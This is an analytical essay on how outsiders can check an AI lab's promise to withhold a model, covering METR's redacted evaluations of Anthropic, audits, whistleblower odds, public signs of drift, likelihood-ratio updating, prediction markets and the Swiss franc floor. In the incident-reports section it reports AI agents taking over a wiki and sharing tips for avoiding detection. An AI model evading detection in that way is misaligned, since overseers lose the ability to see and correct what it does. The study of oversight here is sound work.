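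According to the same article, METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories of sensitive information it defined beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into those categories. Someone who read only the September coverage might not expect this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its largest study of the company so far and shows how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024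 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable because a detailed warning can make rivals hurry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR started this work in August, before Amodei's promise, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just information in fixed categories. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

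Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the decision may have been harmless. But if a lab can cancel checks, outsiders will hear mostly about the checks it was willing to let finish.

#### What evaluators have caught

Even on these terms, METR has found things that outsiders could not have found. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"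 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026) was harsher, judging in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the report.

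#### Whether evaluators are independent

METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though labs give it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse their money because it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't do the work without their cooperation. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

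METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that this dependence affects METR's work. In the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final report. But until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could have left without public notice. METR was also slow to challenge redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

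Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also thinks the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the criticisms METR has published. The point about revocation is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access and lose only some of its reputation.

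Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that auditors may have little to verify yet. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for a promise to release a model only when it is safe. A promise to withhold a model is much easier to check, because an auditor can use access logs to see who has used the model and training records to see which data went into its successors. METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 dealt with risk and the speed of research, so they did not test this simpler use of evaluators.

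The promise on Model X could provide for it as follows:

"Until this promise ends, an evaluator whom we cannot dismiss may inspect the access logs for Model X and the training records of our other models. On the first day of each month, the evaluator will publish one of three findings: kept, broken, or unable to check. We may not delay or redact the finding."

A finding this short contains no trade secrets, so the lab has no good reason to redact it. The monthly deadline also keeps the lab from quitting unnoticed, because a missing finding would be obvious. False logs could still fool the evaluator, and thieves would target it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

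### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

An auditor visits periodically to check a company's conduct against a written standard. These visits cost less than a permanent team and disturb the staff less, but a twelve-month promise could expire before the first annual audit. For a promise this short, an auditor should arrive without notice and examine logs that the lab cannot alter.

Incident reports depend on the lab reporting on itself. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but researchers later found that it had kept quiet about an earlier episode. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips for avoiding detection. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence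 that nothing has gone wrong. California requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but giving access to one more partner than the lab promised would not normally count as one.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach when many people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 10% if five people know and about 64% if fifty do. Adding a partner may involve only a handful of people, whereas training a successor on the model's outputs probably takes a large team. With a 64% chance of detection, the bond in the earlier example falls from $12.7 billion to about $2.4 billion.

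This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but a shared fear could keep all fifty quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. California now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of its AI law, but breaking a voluntary promise may not count as either. A lab could close this gap by stating in the promise that any employee may report a suspected breach to the evaluator without punishment.

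### How often labs can show that they kept a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the best available base rate in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They studied the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

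The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero here means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have done what it promised. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. They also have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and some develop few models of their own. The 53% is therefore closer to the chance that an outsider can confirm from public documents that a lab has kept its word than to the chance that the lab has done so. For a promise about a withheld model, the 17% may be the better guide.

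The study recommends that commitments be precise, tailored to the company and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months. A lab that published monthly findings on Model X would do much better than most of these companies, even if it behaved no differently.

### Public signs of drift

Drift is a lab's gradual movement towards breaking its promise or making it meaningless, before any open breach. Outsiders without access to logs can look for drift in what the lab publishes, sells and says. The table lists seven signs, each of which has an innocent explanation that is often correct.

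| Sign | Real case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to policy texts | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a requirement two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for it | The lab has learned that the old rule worked badly |
| Model identifiers in product code | Outsiders spotted identifiers for a coming model in Anthropic's product code before the June 2026 release of Fable 5 | Staff and partners use the same software as customers |
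| Growing partner lists | Project Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks | More defenders need the model |
| Pricing and capacity deals | In April 2026 Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output | Partners have to pay for the computing power they use |
| Changed language to investors and officials | OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 described its mission without the word "safely", which had appeared in the previous filing | The new text is shorter and closer to the company's charter |
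| Departures of safety staff | Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future models, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken second place to products | People also leave for better jobs or after personal quarrels |
| Missed reports | xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published it in August | A small team needed more time, and a draft was already public |

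Identifiers in product code are probably the most useful of these signs for predicting a release date, because engineers tend to add them shortly before they need them. A price list is less informative, since a lab needs one for partners anyway. A sudden drop to a price ordinary customers would pay would be a better sign, as would a large purchase of computing capacity that starts in the month the promise expires. But labs buy capacity years ahead for many purposes, and an outsider can rarely tell which model it is for.

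It is easy to read too much into a departure. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan, several colleagues publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead. But Coxon worked on pretraining, and his complaint was about the race to superintelligence. His resignation is strong evidence about morale, but it reveals very little about whether Anthropic would release a particular model early. A resignation by the person who approves releases, in the month before a promised date, would deserve much more weight.

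A missed deadline is the easiest sign of drift to check, provided the lab has set one. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A week's delay would mean little, but if the proposal never appears, outsiders should trust the company's other voluntary plans less.

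### From signs to a probability

An outsider who sees one of these signs needs to decide how much to change their estimate. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that the lab will release Model X this quarter. That is reasonable for a promise under some pressure, since the promise in the earlier example with a likely rival had a 60% chance of lasting a year, or about a 12% chance of failing each quarter.

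Now suppose someone finds an identifier for Model X in the lab's product code. If that happens in 40% of quarters with a release and 10% of quarters without one, it is four times as likely when a release is coming. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 4. The partner list then grows faster than expected, with a likelihood ratio of 2. A chance of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each sign multiplies the odds by its ratio:

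1/9 × 4 × 2 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 are a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

This probability is too high if the signs share a cause. For example, the lab may have recently approved sixty more hospitals as partners, which would lengthen the list and also require engineers to add the model to the software the hospitals use. In that case, the longer list adds little evidence once the outsider has counted the identifier. If it adds none, the odds are 4 to 9, and the probability is about 31%.

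The difference can change what the hospital in the earlier example should do. It should hurry its repairs if it puts the chance of an attack above 5%. If an early release would lead to an attack on the hospital 15% of the time, a 47% chance of release means about a 7% chance of attack, so the hospital should hurry. With a 31% chance of release, the chance of attack is slightly below 5%, so the hospital can keep to its schedule.

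People who watch for many signs will find some by chance. In quarters without a release, if each of the seven signs appears independently 20% of the time, at least two will appear 42% of the time. Counting the missing signs as well corrects for this. If the other five are absent and each absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the 47% falls to about 23%.

All these ratios are guesses, because labs have withheld too few models for anyone to measure them. Writing them down before looking for signs still helps, because otherwise someone who already distrusts a lab can treat every new partner as proof of drift.

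### What market prices can add

Central banks face a continuous public test of their promises, because investors bet large sums on what they will do. The simplest measure compares ordinary government bonds, which pay a fixed sum, with inflation-linked ones, which pay more if prices rise. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.2% and a ten-year linked bond yields 1.9%, the break-even rate is 2.3%, the average inflation at which the two would pay about the same. If that rate rises well above the bank's target and stays there, investors probably do not believe the target.

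Break-even rates reflect more than expected inflation. Investors will pay extra for protection against inflation, which pushes the rate up. In a panic they avoid inflation-linked bonds because these are harder to sell, which pushes the rate down. Partly for that reason, the ten-year rate in the United States fell close to zero in late 2008.

Futures on the Federal Reserve's interest rate show more directly what traders expect from the next decision. Their price is 100 minus the average rate that traders expect over a month. Suppose the rate is 4%, and the Fed may cut it by 0.25 points at the start of next month. A price of 96.10 for next month's futures implies an average rate of 3.90%. That is 0.10 points below the current rate, or 40% of the possible cut, so traders put the chance of a cut at about 40%.

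Prediction markets could do something similar for a lab. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a given date and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. Comparing contracts with different dates shows when traders expect a release. If a contract on a release by the end of March costs 10 cents and one on a release by the end of June costs 25 cents, the implied chance of a release in the second quarter, assuming none in the first, is 15/90, or about 17%.

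Exchanges such as Polymarket already offer contracts on AI models, including their release dates, and prices can move within minutes of new information. In August 2025, Polymarket had a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. While OpenAI was presenting GPT-5 on 7 August, the price of a bet on OpenAI fell from roughly 75 cents to under 20. The market later paid out on Google. Traders were betting on a public ranking based on users' votes, so the price was not an estimate of which model was more capable or more dangerous.

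A contract on a release promise would need to be worded as carefully as the promise itself. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a contract on "general release of Claude Mythos Preview" would have paid nothing, while one on "any Mythos-class model" would have paid in full. For Model X, the contract should use the score in the annex and settle according to the tester's finding.

Even a well-worded prediction market contract on whether the lab will break its promise would give outsiders less information than bond prices do. Investors trade billions of dollars' worth of government bonds every day, so nobody can cheaply distort the price for long. In a small prediction market, a bet of a few thousand dollars may move the price several cents. A lab with billions at stake could easily afford to keep the price of a breach contract low and then cite it as proof that people trust the promise. Other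 traders would profit by betting against the lab, but only if they noticed and were willing to risk enough money.

An engineer who knows the launch date could make the market price more accurate by betting on it, but other people may stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders. Labs also have reasons to forbid such bets, and OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 over the use of confidential information on prediction markets. If a ban works, the price mostly reflects what outsiders already knew from signs like those in the table, so someone who has counted those signs should not treat the price as independent evidence.

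### Switzerland's last reassurance

In September 2011, investors worried about the euro were buying so many Swiss francs that the franc's rise threatened Swiss exporters. The Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to enforce this limit. The bank kept this promise for more than three years.

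On 18 December 2014 the bank repeated its commitment and announced a negative interest rate to discourage people from holding francs. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said on Swiss television that the floor had to remain the cornerstone of the bank's monetary policy. The bank abandoned the floor on 15 January. The euro fell below 0.90 francs within minutes before recovering to around one franc, Swiss shares dropped by about 9%, and at least one currency broker became insolvent.

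Danthine could hardly have said anything else. If he had expressed doubt, investors would have rushed to sell euros to the bank at 1.20 francs, and the bank would have lost heavily on the euros it bought each day. A bank therefore has to sound firm whether it means to keep its floor or is about to drop it. Suppose it would give such a reassurance 95% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Hearing the reassurance should then lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of an exit from 10% to only about 9.5%.

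Reassurance can even be a bad sign, because journalists ask for it more often when a promise is in trouble. The negative interest rate was an action rather than a statement, but it was no better as evidence. The bank wanted to make francs less attractive whether or not it kept the floor, and it cut the rate further on the day it abandoned the floor.

A lab has less to fear than a central bank from hinting at a change of plan, because nobody can drain a lab's reserves overnight. But a lab that planned an early release would still want to surprise its rivals, and it could truthfully say until the last week that it had not decided. A week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that it still lacked the necessary safeguards. That may have been accurate while its staff finished their tests, but a hospital that was reassured by the statement had seven days to change its plans.

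A reassurance is more informative if a lab that planned to break its promise would not want to give it. Examples include adding $1 billion to the bond or extending the notice period from 60 days to 120. If a lab under pressure offers only words, outsiders should look at how much keeping the promise will soon cost it. In January 2015, investors widely expected the European Central Bank to announce huge bond purchases on the 22nd, which would weaken the euro and force the Swiss to buy far more of it. Outsiders could therefore see that keeping the floor was about to become much more expensive.
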